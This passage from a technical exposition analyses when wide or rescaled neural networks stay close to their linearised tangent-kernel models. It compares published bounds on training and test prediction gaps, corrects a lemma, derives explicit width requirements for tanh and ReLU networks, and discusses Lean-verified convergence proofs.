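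Replacing h by αh multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared Jacobian norm by α². The left-hand side becomes

(1/α) · ‖αh(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖/‖Dh(θ₀)‖².

It falls as 1/α if the initial output is zero. Otherwise it approaches a constant, which may or may not be small.

The approximation for the gradient's length is accurate when the residual lies along the directions with the largest singular values. If the residual lies along the slowest direction, the gradient is shorter by the factor σ_min/σ_max, and the loss falls by a smaller fraction. In the earlier numerical example, the criterion's left-hand side is 0.5/20² = 0.00125, while the corresponding ratio in the convergence condition of Theorem 5.1 is 0.5/σ_min² = 0.5/100 = 0.005. This gap widens as the conditioning gets worse, so the criterion's left-hand side can be small even when the slow directions still pose a problem.

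Large initial weights and large widths can both have the same effect as α. Consider a ReLU network with q layers and no biases. Multiplying its initial weights by λ has the same effect on the criterion as multiplying its output by λ^q. For width, consider a sum of m independent random units, multiplied by a factor α(m). If the units' outputs average to zero, they partly cancel, and the initial output is of order √m·α(m). The squared norm of the Jacobian is of order m·α(m)². The second derivative is only of order α(m), because each unit depends on its own parameters alone. The criterion's left-hand side is then at most of order

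1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

This goes to zero as the network widens if α(m) = 1/√m. But if α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and even an infinitely wide network may not enter the linear regime. Chizat and colleagues therefore do not regard width as the cause of linear behavior.

### Bounds for a limited time and for all times

Their Theorem 2.3 turns the criterion into a bound for squared error. Suppose that, within a distance ρ of θ₀, the Jacobian's norm is at most Lip(h) and its Lipschitz constant is at most L_n. Then

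‖αh(θ_T) − αh_lin(θ̄_T)‖ ≤ T² Lip(h)² L_n ‖r₀‖²/α,

as long as T·Lip(h)·‖r₀‖/α ≤ ρ. Here h_lin is the vector of the linearised model's training outputs before scaling.

The proof starts from the fact that the residual never grows. The parameters therefore move at a speed of at most Lip(h)‖r₀‖/α, and their drift at time t is at most t times this speed. The tangent kernel K_t changes by at most 2Lip(h)L_n times the drift. The difference e_t between the two models' scaled training outputs obeys

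de_t/dt = −K₀e_t + (K_t − K₀)r_t.

The term −K₀e_t can only shrink the difference. The other term has length at most 2t·Lip(h)²L_n‖r₀‖²/α, and integrating this limit from 0 to T gives the bound. For other smooth losses, the term that replaces −K₀e_t can amplify the difference, and Chizat and colleagues' constant then grows exponentially with T.

No σ_min appears, so the bound also covers badly conditioned problems. The price is the factor T². Theorem 2.4 removes the dependence on time for well-conditioned problems. For squared error and zero initial output, it requires

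α > 32σ_max L_n‖y‖/σ_min³.

The residual then shrinks at least as fast as e^{−σ_min² t/4}. As α grows, the drift and the difference in training outputs are both of order 1/α at all times, and the path separation is of order log(α)/α².

Theorem 5.1 from the previous section gives a stronger result here. For the scaled model, it requires only α > 4L_n‖y‖/σ_min², and it bounds the distance between the paths by a constant times 1/α², without the logarithm. The logarithm comes from how Chizat and colleagues integrate the difference in outputs. Up to a time proportional to log α, they multiply the difference's largest possible value by the elapsed time, and they use its exponential decay only after that. Using the decay from the start avoids the logarithm.

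### Inputs outside the training set

Proposition A.1 in Chizat and colleagues' appendix extends the result to unseen inputs. Let M₁ be the largest initial gradient length ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖ over a set of test inputs, and M₂ the largest gradient Lipschitz constant L(x) over the same set. The proposition assumes that the path separation at time T is at most C·log(α)/α², and concludes that the prediction gap at every input in the set is at most

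C · (log α/α) · (M₁ + ½C·M₂·log α).

The proof splits the gap into the Taylor remainder and the effect of the path separation, as in the basic inequality. But it wrongly bounds the Taylor remainder by ½αM₂‖θ_T − θ̄_T‖², which uses the path separation. The bound should use the drift ‖θ_T − θ₀‖, because the Taylor expansion is taken at θ₀.

The error makes the proposition false as stated. A counterexample is the previous section's model without its constant term, f(x;θ) = xθ + c(x − 1)θ². Training αf on x = 1 with target r again gives zero path separation, and both models end at θ = r/α. C can then be arbitrarily small, so the proposition implies that the gap is too. But at x = 2 the network predicts 2r + cr²/α and the linearised model predicts 2r, a gap of cr²/α.

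The repair needs only one more assumption, which Theorem 2.4 supplies when the initial output is zero. If the drift is at most D/α, the gap is at most

½αM₂(D/α)² + αM₁·C·log(α)/α² = (½M₂D² + C·M₁·log α)/α.

The corrected bound therefore still gives the rate log(α)/α. It is slightly better than the published formula, which has a squared logarithm in the remainder term. Theorem 5.1's bound on the path separation removes the remaining logarithm, so the gap is of order 1/α. In the example, D = r and M₂ = 2c, so the corrected remainder term is exactly cr²/α.

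Zhu has checked the correct form of this step in Lean for two-layer networks. The theorem bounds the Taylor remainder at any input in terms of the distance from θ₀. It assumes that the training residual decays exponentially, and it does not bound the path separation.

### Error that grows linearly with training time

Theorem 2.3 overestimates how fast the error grows during long training. In *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023) replaced the theorem's factor of T² with T. They wanted a bound without σ_min because the image networks that Chizat and colleagues trained in the linear regime were badly conditioned and converged slowly.

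Let R₀ = ½‖r₀‖² be the initial loss before the division by α². For squared error and any T up to α²ρ²/R₀, they prove that

‖αh(θ_T) − αh_lin(θ̄_T)‖ ≤ 6T·L_n·R₀/α.

The difference also never exceeds √(8R₀), since neither model's residual can grow beyond its initial length √(2R₀). Unlike the older bound, the new one does not involve Lip(h).

Part of the improvement comes from a better bound on the drift. The loss R/α² falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters, and it can fall by at most R₀/α² in total. The integral of the squared speed is therefore at most R₀/α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the path is at most the square root of T times this integral, so

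‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ √(T·R₀)/α.

The drift grows at most as √T because fast movement lowers the loss quickly, and the loss can only fall by a limited amount. Using this bound in the proof of Theorem 2.3 improves T² to T^{3/2} but still leaves a factor of Lip(h).

To remove the rest, Boix-Adserà and Littwin compare the solutions of the two residual equations directly. Suppose for simplicity that the network's Jacobian jumps from J₀ to J₀ + B at the start and then stays fixed. The residuals at time t are then r₀ multiplied by two different matrix exponentials. Their lemma bounds the difference:

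‖e^{−(J₀+B)(J₀+B)ᵀt} − e^{−J₀J₀ᵀt}‖ ≤ 2‖B‖√t.

A single training example with slope σ shows where the √t comes from. Changing the slope to σ + b changes e^{−σ²t} by about 2σbt·e^{−σ²t}. This change is small when σ is large, because the residual vanishes quickly, and when σ is small, because the kernel hardly changes. It is largest at σ = 1/√(2t), where it is about 0.86·b√t. For matrices, one moves gradually from J₀ to J₀ + B and bounds the derivative of the exponential in the same way. The lemma contributes one factor of √T, and the bound on the drift, ‖B‖ ≤ L_n√(T·R₀)/α, contributes another √T and the 1/α, so the product scales as T/α.

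In real training the Jacobian changes continuously, so the solution is no longer a single exponential. Boix-Adserà and Littwin write it as the limit of a product of many exponentials, one for each short time interval. They then prove a general bound on the difference between two such products, which depends on the largest change in the Jacobian and on the total change along the way.

A shorter argument, which is not in their paper, gives the same rate with a smaller constant. Write B_s = J(θ_s) − J₀. The equation for e_t has the solution

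e_T = ∫ e^{−K₀(T−s)} (J₀B_sᵀ + B_sJ(θ_s)ᵀ) r_s ds,

with s running from 0 to T. For the term with J₀B_sᵀ, the norm of e^{−K₀u}J₀ is at most 0.43/√u, again because large singular values decay quickly. Integrating gives at most 0.96T·L_n·R₀/α. For the other term, J(θ_s)ᵀr_s is α times the velocity of the parameters. Its integral is at most αL_n/2 times the squared length of the path, or 0.5T·L_n·R₀/α. The constant 6 can therefore be replaced by 1.46.

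Boix-Adserà and Littwin also show that no bound in terms of α, T, L_n and R₀ alone can grow more slowly. Their example has one parameter and one training output,

h(w) = aw + ½bw², with a = 1/√T, b = L_n and w₀ = 0,

and the target √(2R₀). As w grows, the network's slope a + bw increases, so the network learns faster than its linearised model. By time T, the difference between the outputs is at least T·L_n·R₀/(5α), or √R₀/5 if that is smaller. The initial slope 1/√T makes the model learn on exactly the time scale T. A badly conditioned network has singular values of many sizes, so some pattern of errors is likely to be near this worst case whenever training stops.

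The following table compares the bounds for α = 1000 with R₀, L_n and Lip(h) all equal to 1.

| Bound on the difference in training outputs | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bound, as Boix-Adserà and Littwin restate it | 0.1 | 10 | 1000 |
| Boix-Adserà and Littwin's bound | 0.06 | 0.6 | 2.83 |
| Their lower bound for the worst case | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

At T = 100, the old bound of 10 is useless because the outputs can never differ by more than √8 ≈ 2.83. (The 10 comes from the restated version, which bounds the residual's length by √R₀ when it should use √(2R₀). Chizat and colleagues' own constant gives 20.) The new bound of 0.6 is informative, and the shorter argument lowers it to 0.15. Solving the equations for the worst-case example gives an actual difference of 0.054.

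For a wide two-layer network with the usual 1/√m scaling, α corresponds to √m, so Boix-Adserà and Littwin's bound is of order T/√m. Their theorem formally applies for times T up to order m, but the bound is informative only while T is well below √m. Their results assume gradient flow and a smooth model, so they do not cover large step sizes or ReLU.

The lower bound is consistent with Theorem 2.4, which bounds the error for all time, because the initial slope in the worst-case example depends on T. A longer training time therefore means a different model that learns more slowly. For any fixed model with σ_min > 0, the error on the training set tends to zero if α is large enough, because the model and its linear approximation both fit the targets.

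### Long training and unseen inputs

The T/α theorem concerns the training outputs, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that closeness at a random test point matters most for statistics. The theorem provides this directly if training minimises the expected loss over the whole input distribution. In that case h(θ) is a function of x instead of a vector, and the theorem bounds the root-mean-square difference over all inputs. With a finite training set, the test inputs need a separate argument.

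The basic inequality reduces the problem to the path separation. For the scaled model, and with the new bound on the drift, it reads

|αf(x;θ_T) − αf_lin(x;θ̄_T)| ≤ L(x)·T·R₀/(2α) + α·‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖·‖θ_T − θ̄_T‖.

The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not taken from any of the papers. The simplest approach is to integrate the separation velocity from the previous section, which for the scaled model is

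d(θ_t − θ̄_t)/dt = (1/α)(B_tᵀr_t − J₀ᵀe_t).

The term with B_t has length at most √2·L_n·R₀·√t/α². Using Boix-Adserà and Littwin's bound for e_t, the other term is at most 6σ_max·L_n·R₀·t/α². Integrating both gives

‖θ_T − θ̄_T‖ ≤ (0.95T^{3/2} + 3σ_max T²)·L_n·R₀/α².

The bound on the prediction gap is therefore of order T²/α. For α = 1000, T = 100 and all other constants equal to 1, it is about 31. A trivial argument gives a tighter bound of about 20 in this case, because each model's parameters stay within √(T·R₀)/α of their initial values.

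Elementary integration is wasteful because it ignores that training pulls the two paths back together in every direction that affects the training outputs. Write δ_t = θ_t − θ̄_t, and let q_t = h(θ_t) − h_lin(θ_t) be the Taylor remainder on the training inputs. Since e_t = α(J₀δ_t + q_t), the equation for the separation becomes

dδ_t/dt = −J₀ᵀJ₀δ_t + (1/α)B_tᵀr_t − J₀ᵀq_t.

The term −J₀ᵀJ₀δ_t can only shrink the separation. The term with B_t still contributes at most 0.95T^{3/2}L_nR₀/α². The remainder q_t is at most ½L_n·t·R₀/α². Its effect on the parameters decays quickly where J₀ is large, so the factor 0.43/√u applies again, and it contributes at most 0.29T^{3/2}L_nR₀/α². Together,

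|αf(x;θ_T) − αf_lin(x;θ̄_T)| ≤ [½L(x)·T + 1.24‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖·L_n·T^{3/2}]·R₀/α.

This is of order T^{3/2}/α and does not involve σ_max. In the example, the bound falls from 31 to about 1.3.

The exponent 3/2 is the best possible without further assumptions. An example is a model with two parameters, u and v, that both start at zero. Its training output is u/√T + L_n·uv, and its output at one test input is v. At the start, the training output doesn't depend on v to first order, so training the linearised model never changes v, and its test prediction stays at zero. In the original model, v affects the training output once u is nonzero, so training changes v too. For T well below α, the original model's scaled test prediction reaches about 0.4T^{3/2}L_nR₀/α.

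In the example, the test predictions differ by about 0.4, while the training outputs differ by only about 0.0035. Keeping the test gap small in the worst case therefore requires α to grow as T^{3/2}, not just as T. The example is extreme because the test prediction depends only on a parameter that has no effect on the training outputs at first.

### Published bounds at unseen inputs

Several published results cover unseen inputs, but they compare different things or need extra assumptions, and they use the width in place of α. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the difference between the predictions of a ReLU network of width m and those of the infinite-width kernel predictor. The bound is of order m^{−1/24}√(ln m) and holds at all training times and for all inputs of limited size. It shrinks very slowly as the width grows, since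 halving m^{−1/24} takes a network about 17 million times as wide.

*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) bounds the root-mean-square difference over the whole input distribution up to a chosen time T, for deep networks with smooth activations. The theorem needs no condition on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, but it requires a width m of order T⁴/ε² and a training set of order T²/ε², up to logarithms. The squared difference at time t is then at most t²ε, plus a term for the mismatch between the initial kernel and the limiting one. With enough data, the difference at time T is therefore at most of order T²/m^{1/4}.

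Bowman and Montúfar's bound is tighter for the patterns that the network learns quickly. On the span of the k eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, the factor t becomes (1 − e^{−λt})/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the k-th largest eigenvalue. But they compare the network with an ideal kernel method that has infinite data, so their bound includes finite-sample error. The prediction gap excludes this error because the network and its linear approximation train on the same examples.

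The dependence on time can be much weaker if the target function is easy to learn. Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, study two-layer networks of width M with smooth activations, trained by gradient descent. Their bound on the root-mean-square error relative to the true regression function includes a term of order B³/√M, where B bounds the drift. If the drift grew as √T, this term would be of order T^{3/2}/√M, the same rate as in the calculation above with α = √M.

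Nguyen and Mücke show that the drift is often much smaller. They describe the target's smoothness by an exponent s, which is larger when the target lies mostly along the kernel's eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. When s ≥ ½, the infinite-width kernel model can represent the target exactly, and the drift is at most 160·log T with high probability, provided the network is wide enough and training stops at a time suited to the sample size. The term B³/√M therefore grows only as (log T)³. For rougher targets with s < ½, the drift bound grows as T^{1/2−s}, up to logarithmic factors, and approaches the general √T rate as s goes to zero.

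## Two-layer networks: explicit constants and the width they require

The bounds so far take the gradient Lipschitz constants as given. For a network with one hidden layer, one can calculate them. Take

f(x;θ) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x),

where m is the width. Hidden unit j, also called a neuron, has a vector of input weights w_j and an output weight a_j, and training adjusts both. The function σ is the activation. The main example below is tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1.

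### The second derivative

Change each a_j by u_j and each w_j by v_j, and write z_j = w_j·x. The second derivative of the output in this direction is

(1/√m) Σ_j [a_j σ''(z_j)(v_j·x)² + 2u_j σ'(z_j)(v_j·x)].

No term mixes the parameters of two different neurons. The matrix of second derivatives therefore consists of one separate block per neuron, and its norm is that of the largest block. Suppose that |a_j| ≤ A, |σ'| ≤ C₁ and |σ''| ≤ C₂. Since 2|u_j|‖v_j‖ ≤ u_j² + ‖v_j‖², the norm is at most

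(A·C₂‖x‖² + C₁‖x‖)/√m.

The gradient scales differently. Its squared length is

(1/m) Σ_j [σ(z_j)² + a_j²σ'(z_j)²‖x‖²],

which is an average over neurons and stays of order one as the network widens. All neurons contribute to the length of the gradient, but only the largest block determines the norm of the second derivative, so the factor 1/√m survives there.

For tanh with ‖x‖ = 1 and output weights of ±1, the exact worst case is 1.24/√m. Zhu's Lean proof has 2C₁ in place of C₁ and uses the bound C₂ = 1, which gives 3/√m.

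Write the bound on the second derivative as c/√m. The drift is at most 2‖r₀‖/σ_min by the general theorem. This does not depend on the width, because σ_min² approaches the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel as m grows. The Taylor remainder at x is therefore at most

½ · (c/√m) · (2‖r₀‖/σ_min)² = 2c‖r₀‖²/(σ_min²√m).

### Many small changes add up

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain how the network can fit its targets while remaining almost linear by comparing two measures of how far the weights move. During training each weight moves by order 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens. But there are of order m weights, so the Euclidean length of the whole movement stays of order one. The earlier lower bound on the distance to any exact fit shows that this length cannot be much smaller.

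Suppose a network has a million neurons and each weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output. The factor 1/√m is also 0.001, so each neuron changes the output by about one millionth, and together they change it by about 1. The curvature of each neuron contributes an error of order 0.001 × 0.001², or one billionth. Even if all these errors have the same sign, they add up to only about 0.001.

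Small movements of individual weights do not guarantee linearity, however. Liu and colleagues consider a network with a nonlinear function φ applied to its output. The second derivative of φ(f) is

φ'(f)·D²f + φ''(f)·∇f∇fᵀ.

The first term still shrinks as 1/√m. The second term has norm |φ''(f)|·‖∇f‖², which does not shrink, so the network stays nonlinear at any width even though each weight barely moves.

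Liu and colleagues also dispute that the scaling argument of Chizat and colleagues explains why wide networks become linear. They argue that a large scale factor α makes the error that training must correct small relative to the model, while greater width leaves the error unchanged and shrinks the second derivative. This distinction depends partly on the units of the parameters, because in the rescaled parameters α(θ − θ₀) of the previous section, scaling also leaves the error and the gradients unchanged and divides the second derivative by α. A more substantial difference is that scaling requires an initial output near zero, whereas a wide network can start with a random output of order one and still be nearly linear.

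### An explicit bound on the prediction gap

The prediction gap also depends on the path separation, which Theorem 5.1 bounds by 180L_nσ_max²‖r₀‖²/σ_min⁵. The following calculation, which is not in any of the papers, gives a better bound that does not depend on σ_max and has σ_min³ instead of σ_min⁵ in the denominator.

Without scaling, two terms in the previous section's equation can increase the separation. The first is B_tᵀr_t, where B_t is the change in the Jacobian since initialisation. The second is −J₀ᵀq_t, where q_t is the Taylor remainder on the training inputs. Under the condition of Theorem 5.1, the drift is at most 2‖r₀‖/σ_min and the integral of ‖r_t‖ is at most 4‖r₀‖/σ_min², so B_tᵀr_t contributes at most 8L_n‖r₀‖²/σ_min³.

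The remainder q_t is at most 2L_n‖r₀‖²/σ_min². Its effect on the parameters after a further time s involves the matrix e^{−J₀ᵀJ₀s}J₀ᵀ, whose norm is the largest value of σe^{−σ²s} over the singular values σ of J₀. The integral of this norm over all s is at most 1.22/σ_min, so the last term contributes at most 2.44L_n‖r₀‖²/σ_min³. Together,

‖θ_t − θ̄_t‖ ≤ 10.5 L_n‖r₀‖²/σ_min³.

Now apply this to tanh with inputs of length 1, n labels of ±1 and output weights that start at ±1. Suppose that the initial output is zero, so ‖r₀‖ = √n. While the output weights stay below 2 in size, the constant c is at most 1.82. The Jacobian has n rows, so L_n is at most √n·c/√m. No initial gradient is longer than 1. If √m > 7.3n/σ_min², the condition of Theorem 5.1 holds, each output weight moves by less than 1, and the basic inequality gives

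|f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t)| ≤ [3.7(n/σ_min²) + 19.2(n/σ_min²)^{3/2}]/√m

for all times and all test inputs of length at most 1.

For n = 16 and σ_min² = 0.05, the condition requires about 5.5 million neurons. A gap of at most 0.1 requires about 1.2 × 10¹². At that width the Jacobian hardly changes, so smaller constants apply, which lowers the requirement to about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. The published formula in Theorem 5.1 would require almost 4 × 10¹⁹ neurons if σ_max² = 16, its largest possible value here.

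Controlling the path separation requires nearly all of this width. About 10⁸ neurons are enough to bring the Taylor remainder alone below 0.1. A bound on the remainder can therefore be far smaller than the best available bound on the prediction gap.

### The machine-checked convergence theorem

Zhu's main theorem covers the same kind of network, with fixed biases inside the activation. The activation must be bounded and have a bounded, Lipschitz derivative. Zhu verified in Lean that tanh meets these conditions. The initial output is exactly zero because Zhu uses the paired initialisation from the previous section, with output weights of +1 and −1.

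The only substantial assumption about the data is that λ₀ > 0, where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix averaged over the random neurons. This assumption fails for some distributions of initial weights. For example, if all weights and biases start at zero and σ = tanh, the average kernel matrix contains only the inner products of the inputs, so it is singular whenever there are more training points than input dimensions.

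If the network is wide enough, Zhu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

‖r_t‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^{−λ₀t/2}.

The proof uses a first-exit argument like the one for Theorem 5.1. It derives a bound on how far each neuron moves, which earlier versions of the work assumed.

One of the theorem's two main width conditions keeps the random initial kernel close to its average. The other keeps the kernel from changing too much during training and requires a far larger width. Zhu calculated both for tanh with inputs drawn at random from a sphere and a failure probability of 0.01. The eigenvalues λ₀ are numerical estimates that Lean does not check.

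| | 16 points in 8 dimensions | 32 points in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated λ₀ | 0.048–0.066 | 0.054–0.086 |
| Width for the initial kernel | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Width for its change in training | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

(The width ranges cover the median and the smallest estimate of λ₀ in ten draws of the inputs.)

With Zhu's constants for tanh, each neuron moves by at most 12n/(λ₀√m). A kernel entry changes by at most 14 times as much. The norm of an n-by-n matrix is at most n times its largest entry, so the kernel changes by at most 168n²/(λ₀√m). The proof needs this to be below λ₀/4, which requires

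m > (672n²/λ₀²)².

Much of this width comes from the proof method, which bounds the movement of each neuron and the change in each kernel entry, although the largest possible changes cannot all occur together. The Euclidean argument above avoids this loss. If σ_min² is at least λ₀/2, as assumed in Zhu's proof, the Euclidean argument requires m > 210n²/λ₀². That is about 1.6–2.3 × 10⁷ neurons for the 16 points and 3.1–7.3 × 10⁷ for the 32 points, although the guaranteed decay rate is half of Zhu's. The condition on the initial kernel would then determine the total required width, which would fall by a factor of about ten million.

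Zhu also found a way to lower the width needed for the initial kernel. The standard probability bound estimates the variance of the random matrices from their largest possible size. Using their actual covariance reduces the estimated width by a factor of about 40 to 60 for the 16 points and 110 to 140 for the 32 points, at the accuracy the proof needs. The main theorem does not use this refinement yet, and doing so would make little difference to the total unless someone also improved the other condition.

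### The linearisation result that remains conditional

The main theorem concerns the training error and does not bound the difference between the network and its linearised model. The separate Lean theorem mentioned in the previous section bounds the Taylor remainder at any input x by

(L₀/(2√m)) · (2√K_max ‖r₀‖/ρ)².

Here L₀ is Zhu's constant for the second derivative, K_max is an upper bound on the kernel's largest eigenvalue, and the residual decays at least as fast as e^{−ρt/2}. Lean verifies the bound on the second derivative for activations with bounded first and second derivatives. But the theorem takes three facts about training as assumptions:

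- the residual decays at this rate;
- the parameters move at a speed of at most √K_max‖r_t‖;
- the output weights stay bounded on the straight line from θ₀ to θ_T.

The main theorem and its proof supply facts of this kind, with ρ = λ₀/2. Zhu has not yet combined the two results in Lean, because they use different norms to measure distances between parameter vectors. Once they are combined, a bound on the prediction gap would still need the path separation.

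Replacing this theorem's drift bound with Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's tighter one would reduce the bound on the remainder by a factor of 2K_max/ρ. For 16 points with λ₀ = 0.05, this factor is at least 80 if K_max is 1 or more.

### Why the choice of norm matters

The main theorem measures a change in the parameters by the largest change in any neuron, that is, the largest |u_j| or ‖v_j‖. Consider a change of size 1 in this norm, with u_j = 1 and v_j = x/‖x‖ for every neuron. At w_j = 0, the mixed part of the second derivative is

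(2/√m) Σ_j σ'(0)‖x‖ = 2√m·σ'(0)‖x‖.

The norm of the second derivative is therefore of order √m instead of 1/√m. The two results are consistent because a change of size 1 in every neuron has Euclidean length √(2m), and the second derivative is multiplied by the square of that length.

Zhu points out that combining this norm with a movement bound of order one gives an upper bound of order √m on the remainder, so this proof fails. The network may still be close to its linear approximation, since the actual remainder could be smaller than this bound.

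The proof can also be repaired without changing the norm. Zhu's own argument shows that each neuron moves by at most C/√m, with C independent of the width. Using this in place of the movement bound of order one gives a remainder of order

√m · (C/√m)² = C²/√m,

which is the expected rate. The price is a much larger constant. For tanh with 16 points and λ₀ = 0.05, C is 3,840, and the bound on the remainder is about 1.8 × 10⁷/√m. The Euclidean bound for σ_min² = 0.05 is roughly 1,200/√m. Both norms can therefore give the right dependence on width, but the Euclidean norm is far better for estimating how wide a network has to be.

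### ReLU and activation flips

The calculations above do not apply to ReLU, because the network's gradient with respect to w_j jumps between zero and a_jx/√m when w_j·x changes sign. Proofs for ReLU instead rely on counting how many neurons can flip (switch between active and inactive) on a given input.

Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training error. They train only the input weights, which start as standard normal random numbers. If a neuron's weight vector moves by at most R, the neuron can flip on an input x of length 1 only if |w_j(0)·x| < R. Since w_j(0)·x is a standard normal random number, the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. In a network with a million neurons and R = 0.001, about 800 neurons can flip on average.

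For a ReLU network with output weights of ±1, the kernel entry for two training inputs is their inner product times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. It therefore changes by at most the fraction of neurons that switch on or off for either input, which is about 1.6R on average. Summing over all n² entries and allowing a failure probability of δ bounds the change in the kernel by about 1.6n²R/δ. To keep the kernel well-conditioned, R has to be of order δλ₀/n² or less.

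The movement of each neuron is of order √n‖r₀‖/(λ₀√m), and ‖r₀‖ is of order √(n/δ). Combining these estimates gives the width in Du and colleagues' theorem,

m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

If the initial weights have standard deviation κ instead of 1, a smaller κ makes a neuron more likely to start near its kink. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) therefore includes an extra factor of 1/κ² in its width requirement.

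Du and colleagues' theorem covers only the training points, but counting flips also bounds the Taylor remainder at a test input. A neuron that has not flipped is exactly linear in its weights and contributes nothing. If it has flipped, w_j·x has crossed zero during a movement of at most R, so the error in that neuron's activation is at most R. With about 0.8Rm/κ neurons that can flip, the remainder is on average at most

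(1/√m) · (0.8Rm/κ) · R = 0.8√m·R²/κ.

Since R is of order 1/√m, the remainder is again of order 1/√m. Bounding the change in the gradient would give a weaker bound, because the squared length of that change is the fraction of neurons that flip, so the change itself can be of order m^{−1/4}. The remainder is smaller because the neurons that flip are the ones whose activations were already close to zero.

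### A test-point lemma for ReLU

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, bound the full prediction gap for ReLU. They wanted to predict how a network's test error changes when one removes a training example, without retraining the network each time. Their loss includes a penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the movement of the input weights, with 0 < μ < √n, and they keep the output weights fixed. For inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1, their Lemma 4 bounds the gap at a test input, at all training times, by a quantity of order

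n⁴/(μ³δ²κ√m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their notation shows the same parameters for both models, but the proof gives the linearised model its own training equation, so the result does concern the prediction gap.

The penalty pulls each neuron back towards its starting point at rate μ. Fitting the data moves a neuron at a speed of at most √(n/m)·‖r_t‖, and the residual is at most of order √(n/δ) because the loss never increases. Each neuron therefore moves a distance at most of order n/(μ√(δm)). Counting flips bounds how much the kernel changes. Comparing the two training equations bounds the gap, first on the training inputs and then at the test input. Extending the bound to the test input adds a factor of √n/μ.

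The proof does not need the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive, because the penalty stabilises every direction. But the bound becomes infinite as μ goes to zero, so it does not cover ordinary unpenalised training. The probability applies to one test input chosen in advance, so the proof does not rule out a larger gap at some other input for the same initial weights.

The lemma's bound is very loose at practical sizes. Zhang and Zhang trained networks with 10,000 to 80,000 neurons on 5,000 images from two classes of either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Even with the largest allowed penalty, n⁴/(μ³√m) is above six million at the largest width, before dividing by the small numbers δ² and κ. Yet the infinite-width kernel predictor accurately predicted the effects of removing individual training images. For the 40 most influential images, the correlation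 between predicted and actual effects was 0.977 for MNIST and 0.968 for CIFAR-10 at width 10,000, and about 0.996 for both at width 80,000. This is indirect evidence about the prediction gap, since the effects can be highly correlated even if the outputs don't agree closely.

### Linearisation error and kernel fluctuations

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* compares a finite network with its infinite-width limit and separately bounds the linearisation error and the error from the random initial kernel. The network has one hidden layer, both layers train, and all initial weights are standard normal. The activation and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz. Because the initial weights are random, the trained output at a fixed input x is also random. At each training time, its distribution approaches a normal distribution with known mean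 and variance as the width grows.

The paper measures the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference between two random numbers with those distributions, over all ways of drawing them jointly. To bound the linearisation part, the proof uses the same random initial weights for the network and its linearised model, so the resulting bound also applies to the root-mean-square gap between their predictions over random initialisations.

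At a fixed training time t, and ignoring factors that do not depend on the width, the squared errors are at most of order

- (log m)/m for the difference between the network and its linearised model;
- (1 + t²)/m for the difference between the linearised model and the infinite-width limit.

The linearisation bound has another term of order (1 + t⁸)/m^{r/4}, where one can choose r ≥ 5. This term covers rare initialisations where the kernel may be nearly singular, so the proof cannot rule out that the parameters keep moving for a long time. On the remaining initialisations, the bound does not depend on time.

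The main theorem combines the two errors but omits the factor 1 + t² from the bound on the kernel fluctuations. Its rate of (log m)/m for the squared distance holds at a fixed time. The accompanying remark extends the result to training times that grow as any power of the width, but this does not follow from the two separate bounds, because the bound on the kernel fluctuations goes to zero only if t grows more slowly than √m.

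Without the squares, both errors are at most of order 1/√m, up to the logarithm. For a class of strictly convex losses, Plenk and colleagues prove that the prediction gap is at most of order (log m)^c/√m at all times. These upper bounds do not explain Lee and colleagues' finding that the kernel's change during training shrinks as 1/m.

A short calculation, again not taken from the papers, suggests a reason. To leading order, training changes a neuron's output weight by an amount of order 1/√m that does not depend on the sign of a_j. It changes the input weights by a_j times a vector of order 1/√m. Putting these changes into the second derivative gives terms of the form

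(1/√m) · (1/m) · Σ_j a_j g(w_j)

for output weights of ±1, where g depends on the data and the activation. If the signs are random, the sum is typically of order √m instead of m, and the result is of order 1/m. With Zhu's paired initialisation, the terms for the two copies of each neuron cancel exactly. The same cancellation occurs in the leading change of the kernel, so for a fixed dataset and training time the whole prediction gap should typically be of order 1/m.

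The bounds above miss this cancellation because they use only the sizes of the second derivative and the drift. The Gaussian-process paper also suggests that its linearisation bound can be improved, since the squared Wasserstein distance at initialisation is known to shrink as 1/m².

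## Deep networks: following the tangent kernel to a test input

In a deep network, the gradient at a test input depends on the weights of every layer, so explicit constants like those for two-layer networks are much harder to obtain. Lee and colleagues bound the prediction gap for any fixed depth without bounding the path separation. They show that the tangent kernel barely changes during training, then work out how much that change can alter the predictions.

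### The theorem

Take a fully connected network with a fixed number of hidden layers, each of width m. (Lee and colleagues write n for the width.) Every unit adds up the weighted outputs of the layer below, divides the sum by the square root of that layer's width, adds a bias and applies the activation. The weights and biases start as independent normal random numbers. The theorem makes four assumptions:

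- The training inputs are distinct and bounded.
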